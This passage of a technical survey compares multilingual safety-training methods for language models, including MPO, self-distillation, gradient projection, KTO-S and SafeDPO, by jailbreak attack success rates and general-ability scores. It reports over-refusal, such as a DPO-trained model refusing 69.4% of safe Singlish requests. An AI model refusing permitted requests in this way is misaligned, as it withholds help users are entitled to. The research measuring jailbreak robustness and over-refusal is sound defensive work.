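The rival methods reduced general ability only slightly in this experiment too. DPO lowered Llama's average MMMLU score across all seven languages by 0.81 points, and MPO lowered it by 0.67. DPO also left the model slightly better at open-ended questions than MPO did. This experiment suggests that MPO made Llama much safer with about the same small loss of general ability as the other methods.

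#### Which parts matter

Zhao and colleagues also varied the loss on Llama-3.1. The MT-Bench column averages seven languages.

| Variant | MultiJail ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.91 | 5.17 |
| MPO | 5.98 | 5.25 |
| Without $\mathcal{L}_2$ | 4.87 | 4.86 |
| Penalty on output probabilities in place of $\mathcal{L}_2$ | 42.06 | 5.32 |
| No division by answer length | 45.13 | 5.41 |
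| Fixed target gap of 0.5 | 21.17 | 5.09 |
| Fixed target gap of 1.58 | 5.13 | 5.17 |
| Fixed target gap of 2 | 2.12 | 4.47 |
| Fixed target gap of 10 | 2.43 | 4.16 |

Removing $\mathcal{L}_2$ lowered the MT-Bench score by only 0.06 in English, but by 0.85 in Japanese and 0.65 in Bengali. Although the term uses only English prompts, it mainly benefited other languages, which it affects through the shared parameters.

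Using the average English gap, 1.58, as a fixed target for every prompt worked nearly as well as MPO, which uses a separate English target for each prompt. Zhao and colleagues call the fixed target's gains limited, but it had a lower attack success rate than MPO and scored only 0.08 lower on MT-Bench. The English gap may therefore help mainly by indicating how wide a gap the model can support.

Above that width, helpfulness fell quickly. A target of 2 cut the ASR to 2.12%, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score in Arabic from 5.43 to 3.43. The English score fell only from 7.31 to 7.04, so testing helpfulness in English alone would have missed most of the loss.

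### SDRRL: training on translated answers

SDRRL trains the model on translations of the answers it gives in a well-resourced language. This is a form of SFT, so it replaces the alignment loss. It needs translated prompts and answers, but no unsafe answers. SDRRL was designed to improve multilingual ability in general, and any safety it spreads comes from refusals among the copied answers.

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.1, SDRRL lowered the ASR on MultiJail from 31.91% to 12.43%, slightly more than DPO did. Two methods that align hidden states did worse. CLA, which pulls the representations of translated sentences together, lowered the ASR only to 30.24%. LENS, which aligns the part of the representation that languages share and separates the rest, raised it to 49.77%. Both methods are meant to improve general multilingual ability, so these results don't test the consistency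 loss. They do suggest that bringing the representations of different languages closer together is not enough for safety by itself, and that the alignment loss used with the consistency loss is essential.

### MSD: the same model as teacher and student

Qin and colleagues' method, multilingual self-distillation (MSD), needs no reference answers. It uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives a harmful prompt in, for example, Bengali. The teacher receives the same prompt, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali.

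Without any training, the extra context makes the model much safer, cutting the average ASR on MultiJail from 21.21% to 3.75% in Llama-3-8B and from 21.68% to 5.68% in Qwen-3-8B. MSD then trains the student to answer the bare Bengali prompt as the teacher would, updating only the student's parameters.

#### The divergence

At each position in an answer, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss compares the two sets of probabilities:

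$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\tilde w_t \sum_{v} p_S^{t}(v)\,\log\frac{p_S^{t}(v)}{p_T^{t}(v)}\right]$$

$L$ is the length of the answer, and $p_S^t(v)$ and $p_T^t(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to token $v$ at position $t$. The inner sum is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher's distribution.

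Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one beginning a harmful answer and the other a refusal. If the student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is 2.38. It falls to 0.02 once training has moved the student to 0.1 and 0.9. Reversing the divergence penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher favours. Qwen-3-8B ended with an ASR of 12.79% when trained this way, compared with 10.04% using the original direction.

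The two forms of MSD differ in which copy writes the answer. In the on-policy form, the student writes it and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position, so training covers the mistakes the student makes. In the off-policy form, the teacher writes the answer and the student learns to follow it.

The weight $\tilde w_t$ concentrates training on the tokens that decide whether an answer is safe. Before rescaling, it is

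$$w_t = \Big(1-\frac{H_t}{\log K}\Big)\big(1-p_S^t(y_t^*)\big)$$

$H_t$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the teacher's probabilities over its $K=32$ most likely tokens, and $y_t^*$ is the most likely of them. The weight is high when the teacher puts most of its probability on one token and the student gives that token a low probability. If the entropy is zero, a student probability of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.9, and a student probability of 0.95 gives 0.05. Rescaling makes the weights average 1 over each answer. The weights had a modest effect. In Llama-3-8B, they lowered the ASR after on-policy training from 3.33% to 2.03%, but most of the improvement came from the teacher.

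Qin and colleagues train on the divergence alone, so MSD replaces the alignment loss. A developer could in principle add the divergence to an existing loss, but the experiments do not cover that combination.

#### Safety

Qin and colleagues trained on the English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali prompts from XSafety, a set of 2,800 harmful prompts in ten languages. The table shows the average ASR on MultiJail in ten languages, six of which were not used in training. Invalid answers again count as failures.

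| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | SDRRL | MPO | MSD, off-policy | MSD, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.26 | 15.59 | 14.13 | 16.25 | 14.86 | 10.41 | 5.94 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21.68 | 17.08 | 19.53 | 14.16 | 12.44 | 9.90 | 10.04 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.03 | 26.03 | 18.70 | 11.18 | 19.68 | 8.86 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.21 | 8.48 | 8.44 | 12.61 | 11.84 | 2.92 | 2.03 |

Safety spread well beyond the training languages. In Llama-3-8B, the ASR in Swahili dropped from 69.52% to 4.13% with the on-policy form.

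MSD's lead over other methods depends partly on the judge. GPT-4o rated the answers in the table. When Qin and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate answers to a second set of prompts, from PKU-SafeRLHF, SDRRL did slightly better than off-policy MSD on Qwen-3-8B (4.61% against 4.81%), and rDPO, a variant of DPO for noisy data, did slightly better than on-policy MSD on Llama-3-8B (1.41% against 1.67%). The large improvement over the untrained models appeared with every judge.

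The prompts in XSafety are harmful, so over-refusal is a risk. The paper's appendix mentions tests on harmless requests but doesn't give their results.

#### General ability

Qin and colleagues ran MMMLU in 15 languages, including English, and MGSM in 11. KTO and R-DPO in the next table are also methods related to DPO. PolyRefuse strengthens the refusal direction that Wang and colleagues found, without training.

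| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B, MMMLU | Qwen-3-8B, MMMLU | Llama-2-7B, MMMLU | Llama-3-8B, MMMLU | Qwen-2.5-7B, MGSM | Qwen-3-8B, MGSM | Llama-3-8B, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.26 | 64.65 | 32.05 | 48.17 | 63.89 | 64.87 | 56.04 |
| SFT | 50.55 | 59.22 | 24.00 | 17.65 | 52.95 | 73.42 | 20.84 |
| DPO | 58.04 | 65.15 | 31.86 | 41.53 | 62.91 | 65.35 | 53.13 |
| rDPO | 57.92 | 65.26 | 31.96 | 22.86 | 63.16 | 65.89 | 51.89 |
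| KTO | 57.85 | 65.23 | 31.84 | 33.79 | 63.05 | 65.89 | 52.36 |
| ORPO | 57.47 | 65.49 | 31.49 | 34.88 | 59.89 | 67.35 | 47.02 |
| R-DPO | 58.06 | 65.23 | 32.01 | 42.26 | 62.84 | 65.49 | 52.69 |
| SimPO | 57.16 | 65.45 | 31.33 | 35.31 | 55.20 | 67.85 | 47.78 |
| PolyRefuse | 57.90 | 64.61 | 31.20 | 44.01 | 58.69 | 64.29 | 55.60 |
| SDRRL | 57.34 | 65.07 | 27.11 | 34.28 | 58.58 | 62.40 | 42.65 |
| MPO | 58.17 | 64.78 | 31.91 | 47.87 | 62.95 | 64.62 | 54.25 |
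| MSD, off-policy | 58.25 | 66.88 | 31.61 | 46.57 | 60.44 | 75.53 | 55.89 |
| MSD, on-policy | 58.80 | 66.76 | 31.97 | 48.16 | 63.89 | 74.04 | 58.11 |

The table omits the MGSM scores of Llama-2-7B because five of the published averages, including the one for on-policy MSD, are the sum of eleven scores divided by ten. Dividing by eleven gives on-policy MSD an average of 11.64 instead of 12.80, just below SDRRL's 11.75.

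The differences between methods are clearest on Llama-3-8B. Its MMMLU score of 48.17 fell to 17.65 after SFT and 41.53 after DPO, but only to 47.87 after MPO and 48.16 after on-policy MSD. The SFT score is well below the 25 expected from guessing, so the model must often have failed to give a valid option letter. The drop therefore reflects both lost knowledge and a reduced ability to answer in the required format.

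DPO did most of its damage in the weaker languages. Llama-3-8B lost 0.9 points in English, 19.1 in Swahili and 17.6 in Yoruba. On-policy MSD kept all three scores within 0.2 points of their starting values. One likely reason is that the student trains on its own text, with a copy of itself as the target, so the training does little to change its behaviour on other tasks.

The gains in Qwen-3-8B warrant more caution. Before training, the model scored 51.6 on MGSM in English but 75.2 in Thai, an implausible gap if the scores measure mathematical skill. Off-policy MSD raised the English score to 83.6, and SFT raised it to 92.8. Training on harmful prompts teaches no arithmetic, so the training probably changed how the model presents its answers, as may have happened with Gemma in Bu and colleagues' experiment.

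#### What the teacher receives

With the on-policy form, Qin and colleagues tried giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of an English prompt and an instruction to reason. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Teacher's extra context | MultiJail ASR | MMMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.21 | 48.17 | 56.04 |
| Ready-made refusal | 11.55 | 18.58 | 30.65 |
| English prompt only | 6.98 | 30.31 | 16.00 |
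| Reasoning instruction only | 8.00 | 34.56 | 38.62 |
| English prompt and reasoning instruction | 2.03 | 48.16 | 58.11 |

With the ready-made refusal, the model became less safe than with full MSD and lost nearly 30 points on MMMLU. Qin and colleagues suspect that the student learned a shortcut. A teacher that already has the refusal in its context can assign high probabilities by copying, without assessing the request.

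Leaving out either half of the normal context also lowered Llama-3-8B's MMMLU score by at least 13 points, but every version of Qwen-3-8B scored above the untrained model. Whether Llama-3-8B avoids a loss therefore depends on the exact context the teacher receives, which a developer could not have predicted from the Qwen results.

Freezing the teacher also matters. When Qin and colleagues instead moved the teacher's parameters 5% of the way toward the student's at each update, Qwen-3-8B's ASR rose to 35.49%, worse than before training, and its MMMLU score dropped to 58.46.

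### Changing only selected weights

Some methods limit the loss of general ability by changing few parameters. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, pick out neurons that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. They then compute a correction that brings these neurons' responses to harmful prompts in other languages close to the English pattern, with a penalty for changing the responses to harmless prompts. The method needs translated prompts of both kinds but no answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the number of unsafe answers from 282 to 125 out of 2,504, while the score on a multilingual version of MMLU barely changed, from 49.37 to 49.19. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, trace "safety pathways", connected neurons in successive layers that are active together when the model refuses. They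 run ordinary SFT on translated prompts and safe answers, but update less than 1% of the parameters. Llama-3.1-8B's ASR on MultiJail fell from 31.91% to 4.97%, while its MMMLU score went from 51.85 to 51.40. Training an equally small random set of pathways also lowered the ASR, to 8.96%, so most of the gain in Llama came from the data. The choice of pathways mattered much more in Qwen3-8B, where the ASR was 8.29% with the selected pathways and 26.94% with random ones.

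### What data each method needs

All of these methods need translated prompts. They differ mainly in the answers.

| Method | Answers needed | Relation to the alignment loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss with DPO | Safe and unsafe, in English only | Added term |
| MPO | Safe and unsafe, in every language | Replacement |
| SDRRL | The model's own, translated | Replacement, a form of SFT |
| MSD | None | Replacement |
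| Sparse weight editing | None | No training loss |
| Safety pathways | Safe, in every language | SFT on selected parameters |

Qin and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce the answers for the methods they compared with MSD. They put the cost at $650 for SFT, $450 for SDRRL and $1,200 for the methods that need pairs of answers, including MPO. The $1,200 reflects Qin and colleagues' pipeline more than MPO itself, since Zhao and colleagues needed only 100 prompts for MPO and had the model generate its own refusals.

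Using a cheaper model to write the answers can weaken the result. When Qin and colleagues used the open-weight model Qwen3-32B instead, MPO's ASR for Qwen-3-8B on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts rose from 9.08% to 13.04%. ASR rose by 2.45 points for SFT and 2.38 for DPO. Zhao and colleagues had found MPO robust to translation models of different quality, but that experiment did not vary the source of the answers.

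MSD avoids this expense but takes longer to train because the student model generates answers during training. One pass through the data for Llama-3-8B took 2.1 hours on a single GPU, compared with 1.35 hours for DPO and 1.05 for SFT. Even so, when each method was limited to 30 minutes of training, on-policy MSD had the lowest ASR on MultiJail, at 2.69%, compared with 11.09% for DPO and 12.28% for SFT. Qin and colleagues tested only this time limit.

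### When rival teams run the same method

MPO's abstract claims better safety "without degrading general multilingual utility". Two rival teams have since run MPO and published exam scores. Miao and colleagues also include MPO as a baseline, but their figures for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 exactly match those in the original paper, so they add no new evidence.

The table shows nine of the runs. Failures are in per cent, and the last two columns show the change in exam score.

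| Team | Model | Failures before | Failures after | Multilingual MMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 6.0 | −0.67 | +3.40 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 11.0 | 6.8 | −0.04 | +1.60 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 | 30.3 | +0.18 | +0.40 |
| Qin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 21.2 | 11.8 | −0.30 | −1.79 |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B | 21.7 | 12.4 | +0.13 | −0.25 |
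| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3 | 14.9 | −0.09 | −0.94 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7 | 9.3 | −0.22 | +0.91 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6 | 4.0 | −0.80 | −4.44 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 3.4 | −2.21 | +6.36 |

Failure rates are comparable only between results from the same team. Liang and colleagues used their own translated prompts and counted an answer as a failure only if a judge model flagged it as unsafe, so gibberish did not count. This may be one reason Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate starts at 11.3% in their runs and at 37.6% in Zhao and colleagues'.

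MPO made the models safer in every team's experiments, but it did not always beat simpler methods. In Qin and colleagues' runs on Llama-3-8B, plain DPO had a lower ASR on MultiJail than MPO (8.44% vs. 11.84%). Their version of MPO differed from the original in ways that may have weakened it. They trained on refusals written by GPT-4o, whereas Zhao and colleagues used the model's own refusals to keep training close to its natural behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also trained on every language they tested, while Qin and colleagues trained on only four of their ten test languages.

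Multilingual MMLU scores fell in 12 of the 14 models that the three teams trained with MPO. The median loss was about 0.2 points and the largest was 2.21. MGSM scores rose in some models and fell in others, with losses of up to 4.44 points in Liang and colleagues' small Qwen models. Most of these differences are too small to mean much individually, but so many drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The runs support the claim that MPO usually does little harm to general ability, but not that it does none.

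Results for the baselines varied much more between teams. DPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMMLU score by 0.81 points in Zhao and colleagues' paper and Llama-3-8B's by 6.64 points in Qin and colleagues'. The models are closely related, but the training differed. Zhao and colleagues used 700 pairs and learning rates of at most one millionth. Qin and colleagues used 2,800 prompts in four languages and tried learning rates up to 20 times as high, so their models could change much more during training. How much a method lowers general ability therefore depends on how aggressively the model is trained as well as on the loss function.

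SDRRL shows the same dependence. It lowered Llama-3-8B's scores by 13.89 points on MMMLU and 13.39 on MGSM, although it is meant to improve multilingual ability. Qwen-2.5-7B lost less than one point on MMMLU. SDRRL's safety results vary too. Bu and colleagues found that it made most of Qwen-2.5-7B's Swahili answers safe, while in Qin and colleagues' runs the same model still failed on 93.65% of the Swahili prompts in MultiJail. The training languages probably explain much of the difference, since Bu and colleagues included Swahili among their ten languages and Qin and colleagues did not include it among their four.

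Other teams have scrutinized the consistency loss less. Qin and colleagues cite it but do not run it, and neither Liang and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues include it in their comparisons. Shi and colleagues retested it but measured only safety. The only evidence for the 1.93-point drop that Bu and colleagues measured on Qwen-2.5-7B is therefore their own runs. Different teams' measurements of MPO on that model ranged from a gain of 0.18 points to a drop of 2.21, a spread wider than the 1.93-point drop.

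## Experiments that try to protect general ability during safety training

MPO limits changes to the model's English hidden states but, like the consistency loss, does not measure whether the model can still solve problems or follow instructions. Other researchers have tried to protect these abilities during safety training. Most of them worked only in English, so their results suggest methods a multilingual developer could borrow but don't show how well those methods would work in Bengali or Swahili.

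### When two gradients conflict

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. For a small step, a loss changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with the step.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of its safety loss is $g_s = (1, 2)$, and the gradient of a loss for general ability is $g_r = (1, -1)$. A step of $-0.1\,g_s$ lowers the safety loss by 0.5. It also raises the ability loss by 0.1, because the dot product of the two gradients is negative.

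A developer can add the general-ability loss to the sum with weight $\gamma$, so training follows $g_s + \gamma g_r$. In this example, $\gamma = 0.5$ leaves general ability unchanged. A smaller weight lets it decline, and a larger one slows progress on safety more than necessary. The right weight depends on both gradients, which change at every step, but developers usually fix one weight for the whole run.

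Projection recalculates the weight each time by removing the part of the safety gradient that lies along $g_r$:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{g_s\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

Here $\tilde g_s = (1.5, 1.5)$, which is perpendicular to $g_r$. The same step size now lowers the safety loss by 0.45, nine tenths of the earlier reduction, and leaves the other loss unchanged.

The formula also removes the part of the safety gradient that would improve general ability. If the safety gradient were $(2, 1)$, an ordinary step would reduce both losses, but projection would again give $(1.5, 1.5)$, without the gain in general ability. The calculation treats both losses as linear, so it becomes less accurate as the steps get longer.

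### Penalties for drift and a mix of ordinary text

OpenAI used two protections in its InstructGPT models, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced. Training maximised

$$\big(\bar r - \beta\,\bar\Delta\big) + \gamma\,P$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward of the model's answers, $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in their log-probability relative to the reference model, and $P$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to samples of pre-training text. The training objective has two parts. The first, in brackets, is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pre-training text. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the second part was meant to repair losses on public language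 tests, and that setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the plain reinforcement-learning method, PPO. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on both parts to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The first part, the drift penalty, covers only answers to the training prompts, like the reference model in DPO. The second part covers whatever the pre-training sample contains, so it would protect Bengali directly only if the sample included Bengali.

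#### A modified drift term for Singlish

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, changed how a preference method handles drift. They trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3-8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages, to be less toxic in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. Their starting point was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, not pairs of answers. With equal weights for both labels, the loss for one answer is $1 - v$, where

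$$v = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(r - z)\big) & \text{for a good answer}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(z - r)\big) & \text{for a bad answer}\end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the change in the answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $z$ is the divergence between the trained model and the reference, measured on the current batch. Because training treats $z$ as a constant, $z$ does not keep the model close to the reference and only affects how soon the loss levels off.

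Lim and colleagues argue that, for good answers, KTO wrongly gives a stronger push to a model that has drifted further. With $r = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, the slope of $\sigma$ is 0.007 at a divergence $z$ of 5 but 0.25 at a divergence of 10. Their variant, KTO-S, replaces $r - z$ with $r + Sz$, where $S$ is the sign of $r$, and makes the matching change for bad answers. Both slopes in the example are then close to zero. The effect is milder at the $\beta$ of 0.1 used in training, where the slopes change from 0.235 and 0.250 to 0.149 and 0.105. KTO-S also weakens the correction when a bad answer has become more likely, which is when correction is most needed.

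The table shows results on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe Singlish prompts, in per cent.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| KTO-S | 5.1 | 75.2 | 3.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
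| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |
| SFT, then KTO-S | 8.5 | 99.5 | 4.1 |

KTO-S made training steadier than KTO, but its results were no better overall, and when used after SFT, it led to more refusals of safe prompts. The abstract's claim of a 99% reduction in toxicity does not match the table, where toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7% with SFT and KTO, a reduction of 83%.

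The choice of prompts mattered far more than the drift term. DPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the dataset had these only for unsafe prompts, so DPO training included no safe prompts with helpful answers. The resulting model refused 69.4% of safe requests. KTO training had much the same result when Lim and colleagues withheld the safe prompts. The same could happen with the consistency loss, which Bu and colleagues combined with DPO on similarly one-sided prompts.

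Lim and colleagues conclude that safety training hardly affected general performance. The average score on six English tests fell by about 3% after SFT, nearly all of it because of a drop on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. The IFEval score fell from 78.66 to 71.94 after SFT and to 71.46 after SFT and KTO, but rose to 79.86 after KTO alone. The paper doesn't report scores on these tests for KTO-S, so its effect on general ability is unknown.

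### Removing the conflicting part of the gradient

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply projection to full-sized models. Their alignment tax is the general ability lost over the whole training, as defined earlier. Exam scores have no usable gradient, so they use losses on two small English datasets as a stand-in for general ability, one with 200 examples of helpful answers and one with 200 examples of truthful answers.

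Their method, OGPSA (Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment), repeats four steps:

1. At regular intervals, compute the gradient of each reference loss. The interval was 5 steps for DPO and 30 for SFT.
2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1, $u_1, \dots, u_k$, and discard any that are nearly redundant.
3. At every training step, compute the safety gradient and subtract its component along each vector:

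$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \sum_{j=1}^{k}(g_s\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

4. Update the parameters with the result.

Sun and colleagues prove that this direction lowers the safety loss faster than any other direction that leaves the reference losses unchanged to a first approximation. They do not claim that conflicting gradients cause all of the decline in general ability, and they leave measuring the conflicts to later work.

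#### Results and their weak points

The safety data were 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. The comparison runs that included general data also used 10,000 ordinary examples. In the table, StrongReject measures resistance to two jailbreak methods, which disguise harmful requests, and SimpleQA consists of hard factual questions. Higher is better in every column.

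| Model and training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 44.83 | 3.33 | 73.50 | 64.33 |
| SFT | 90.48 | 0.79 | 72.00 | 57.30 |
| SFT with general data | 70.38 | 3.47 | 69.93 | 53.42 |
| SFT with projection | 87.37 | 3.61 | 73.21 | 63.03 |
| DPO | 63.60 | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.22 |
| DPO with general data | 46.89 | 3.29 | 73.21 | 62.85 |
| DPO with projection | 72.64 | 3.35 | 72.79 | 63.40 |
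| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 56.59 | 1.90 | 71.07 | 67.28 |
| DPO | 97.66 | 0.25 | 66.21 | 41.22 |
| DPO with general data | 57.28 | 2.59 | 71.36 | 64.51 |
| DPO with projection | 85.89 | 3.05 | 71.57 | 63.77 |

General ability recovered most clearly in Llama. DPO lowered Llama's IFEval score by 26 points, and projection recovered most of that loss and all of the MMLU loss, but made the StrongReject result 12 points worse. Mixing in general data protected Llama's abilities equally well but left almost none of the safety gain. In Qwen, SFT with general data mixed in did worse than plain SFT on both MMLU and IFEval, so adding general data does not reliably protect general ability.

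Qwen became safer with projection than with plain DPO, which the theory does not predict. Removing part of the safety gradient can only slow the immediate fall in the safety loss, so the improvement must come from how the training generalises or from chance.

The paper's headline figure is an average gain over ten benchmarks. Each gain is relative to the score before training, so benchmarks that start low count heavily. For Qwen trained with SFT and then DPO, projection raised the average gain from 33.98% to 42.74%. About 86% of that improvement comes from SimpleQA, where the score was 3.33 before training, 0.53 after training without projection, and 3.03 after training with it. In the same comparison, MMLU was lower with projection (70.64) than without it (72.14).

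Projection may work partly by preserving the model's willingness to answer questions. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems, Qwen's SimpleQA score after SFT still recovered from 0.79 to 3.44, even though such problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests. The training data consisted of refusals, so the model may have stopped answering short factual questions without losing the facts.

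The results still depend on the reference sets. With DPO, using only the helpfulness examples left SimpleQA at 1.94, while using only the truthfulness examples brought it to 3.17 but lowered IFEval to 61.74. Computing the reference gradients only once did not improve SimpleQA, because the gradients became outdated as the parameters changed.

Projection adds moderate overhead. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes without protection, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data. The number of training tokens rose from 3.97 million to 4.39 million with projection and to 25.21 million with general data.

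A related method protects the outputs of the model's layers instead of its losses. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) collects the inputs that a layer receives on general tasks in a matrix $K$. It restricts each update $\Delta W$ of the layer's weights so that $\Delta W K = 0$, which keeps the layer's outputs for those inputs the same, however large the update is. This is stricter than leaving two average losses unchanged, but it covers only the kinds of text used to build $K$.

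### A safety margin inside the preference loss

Another approach leaves the gradient alone and changes how the loss treats different pairs of answers. Ordinary preference data can reward harm, because the more helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the unsafe one. SafeDPO, a method from 2026, therefore reorders each mixed pair so that the safe answer counts as preferred, and adds a margin to the DPO loss:

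$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l) + C(s_w-s_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and $C$ is a positive constant. If both answers are safe, the margin is zero and the model learns helpfulness from the pair as in ordinary DPO. If only the rejected answer is unsafe, the margin is $-C$, and the model must separate the two answers further before the loss becomes small.

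In the earlier example of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss had fallen to 0.31. Adding a margin of $C = 2$ raises the loss to 1.31 and makes the gradient 2.7 times as large.

#### Deriving the margin

The inventors of SafeDPO added the margin as a heuristic. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive it. They subtract $C$ from the reward of every unsafe answer and use the known form of the best model, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r - Cs)/\beta}$. Comparing its log-probabilities for two answers cancels the unknown constant:

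$$\beta\,(\Delta_w^* - \Delta_l^*) = \log\frac{p_w}{p_l} - C(s_w - s_l)$$

Here $\Delta_w^*$ and $\Delta_l^*$ are the values of $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ for the best model, $p_w$ is the probability that people find $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$, and $p_l = 1 - p_w$. Rearranging gives a condition that the best model satisfies for every pair:

$$R_\theta = e^{-\left[\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)+C(s_w-s_l)\right]} = \frac{p_l}{p_w}$$

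Training can therefore aim to match these two ratios. There are many ways to measure the mismatch, and each gives a different loss with the same ideal solution. One choice gives the SafeDPO loss, $\log(1+R_\theta)$.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer another choice because SafeDPO's weight on a pair, $R_\theta/(1+R_\theta)$, can never exceed 1. Theirs is

$$\frac{R_\theta^{\,1+a} + R_\theta^{-a}}{4}$$

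where $a$ is a positive constant. Both weights are 0.5 at $R_\theta = 1$. At $R_\theta = 7.4$, with $a = 0.2$, the SafeDPO weight is 0.88 and the new one is 2.9, so badly ranked pairs count for more.

The formula has two side effects that matter for general ability. As $R_\theta$ approaches zero, the SafeDPO weight vanishes but the new weight grows again, so training keeps adjusting the model on pairs it already ranks correctly. The recommended margin of $C = 30$ also gives mixed pairs an initial weight of about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for pairs of two safe answers. The training set-up limits the length of each gradient, which keeps the steps finite, but unless the code also limits the weights, one mixed pair in a batch would outweigh all the pairs that teach helpfulness.

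BSO still gave the best combination of helpfulness and safety in the experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, ahead of SFT, SafeDPO and two other methods. On the smaller model, results worsened when $C$ reached 40 or $a$ reached 0.6. The training and test prompts both came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and a reward model scored helpfulness. The results show that answers to these prompts stayed helpful, but the paper reports no exam scores to show whether the models kept their knowledge or mathematical skill.

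### Refusals mixed with harmless look-alikes

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) relies on training data instead of a new loss function. It takes a harmful English prompt, replaces the words that make it harmful with labelled gaps, and translates the template. Filling the gaps with harmful phrases gives a prompt the model should refuse, and filling them with harmless ones gives a similar prompt it should answer. The training set covers 44 languages.

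Refusals made up 10.5% of the SFT training signal, answers to harmless prompts 16%, and general instructions 73.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues then ran DPO on answers the trained model had written. For Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, 91% of the 58,272 pairs contrasted a helpful answer with an unnecessary refusal. The DPO loss included an SFT term on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2.

The table shows the main results for four instruction-trained models. ASR and over-refusal are averages over 60 languages, measured on prompts built from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests kept out of training. MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) are in English.

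| Model | Stage | ASR | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 15.9 | 4.5 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| | SFT | 1.7 | 14.1 | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 63.6 | 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before | 21.5 | 2.7 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| | SFT | 4.3 | 28.4 | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Apertus-8B | Before | 10.3 | 10.3 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
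| | SFT | 3.0 | 13.4 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Before | 2.3 | 23.2 | 70.2 | 80.2 |
| | SFT | 3.0 | 13.5 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 1.3 | 6.0 | 64.0 | 72.4 |

Safety improved almost as much in languages outside the training data as in those included in it. Llama's attack success rate fell from 16.0% to 2.1% in 16 unseen languages and from 16.0% to 2.0% in the training languages. Training on a broad enough set of languages can therefore improve safety in other languages without a cross-language term in the training objective.

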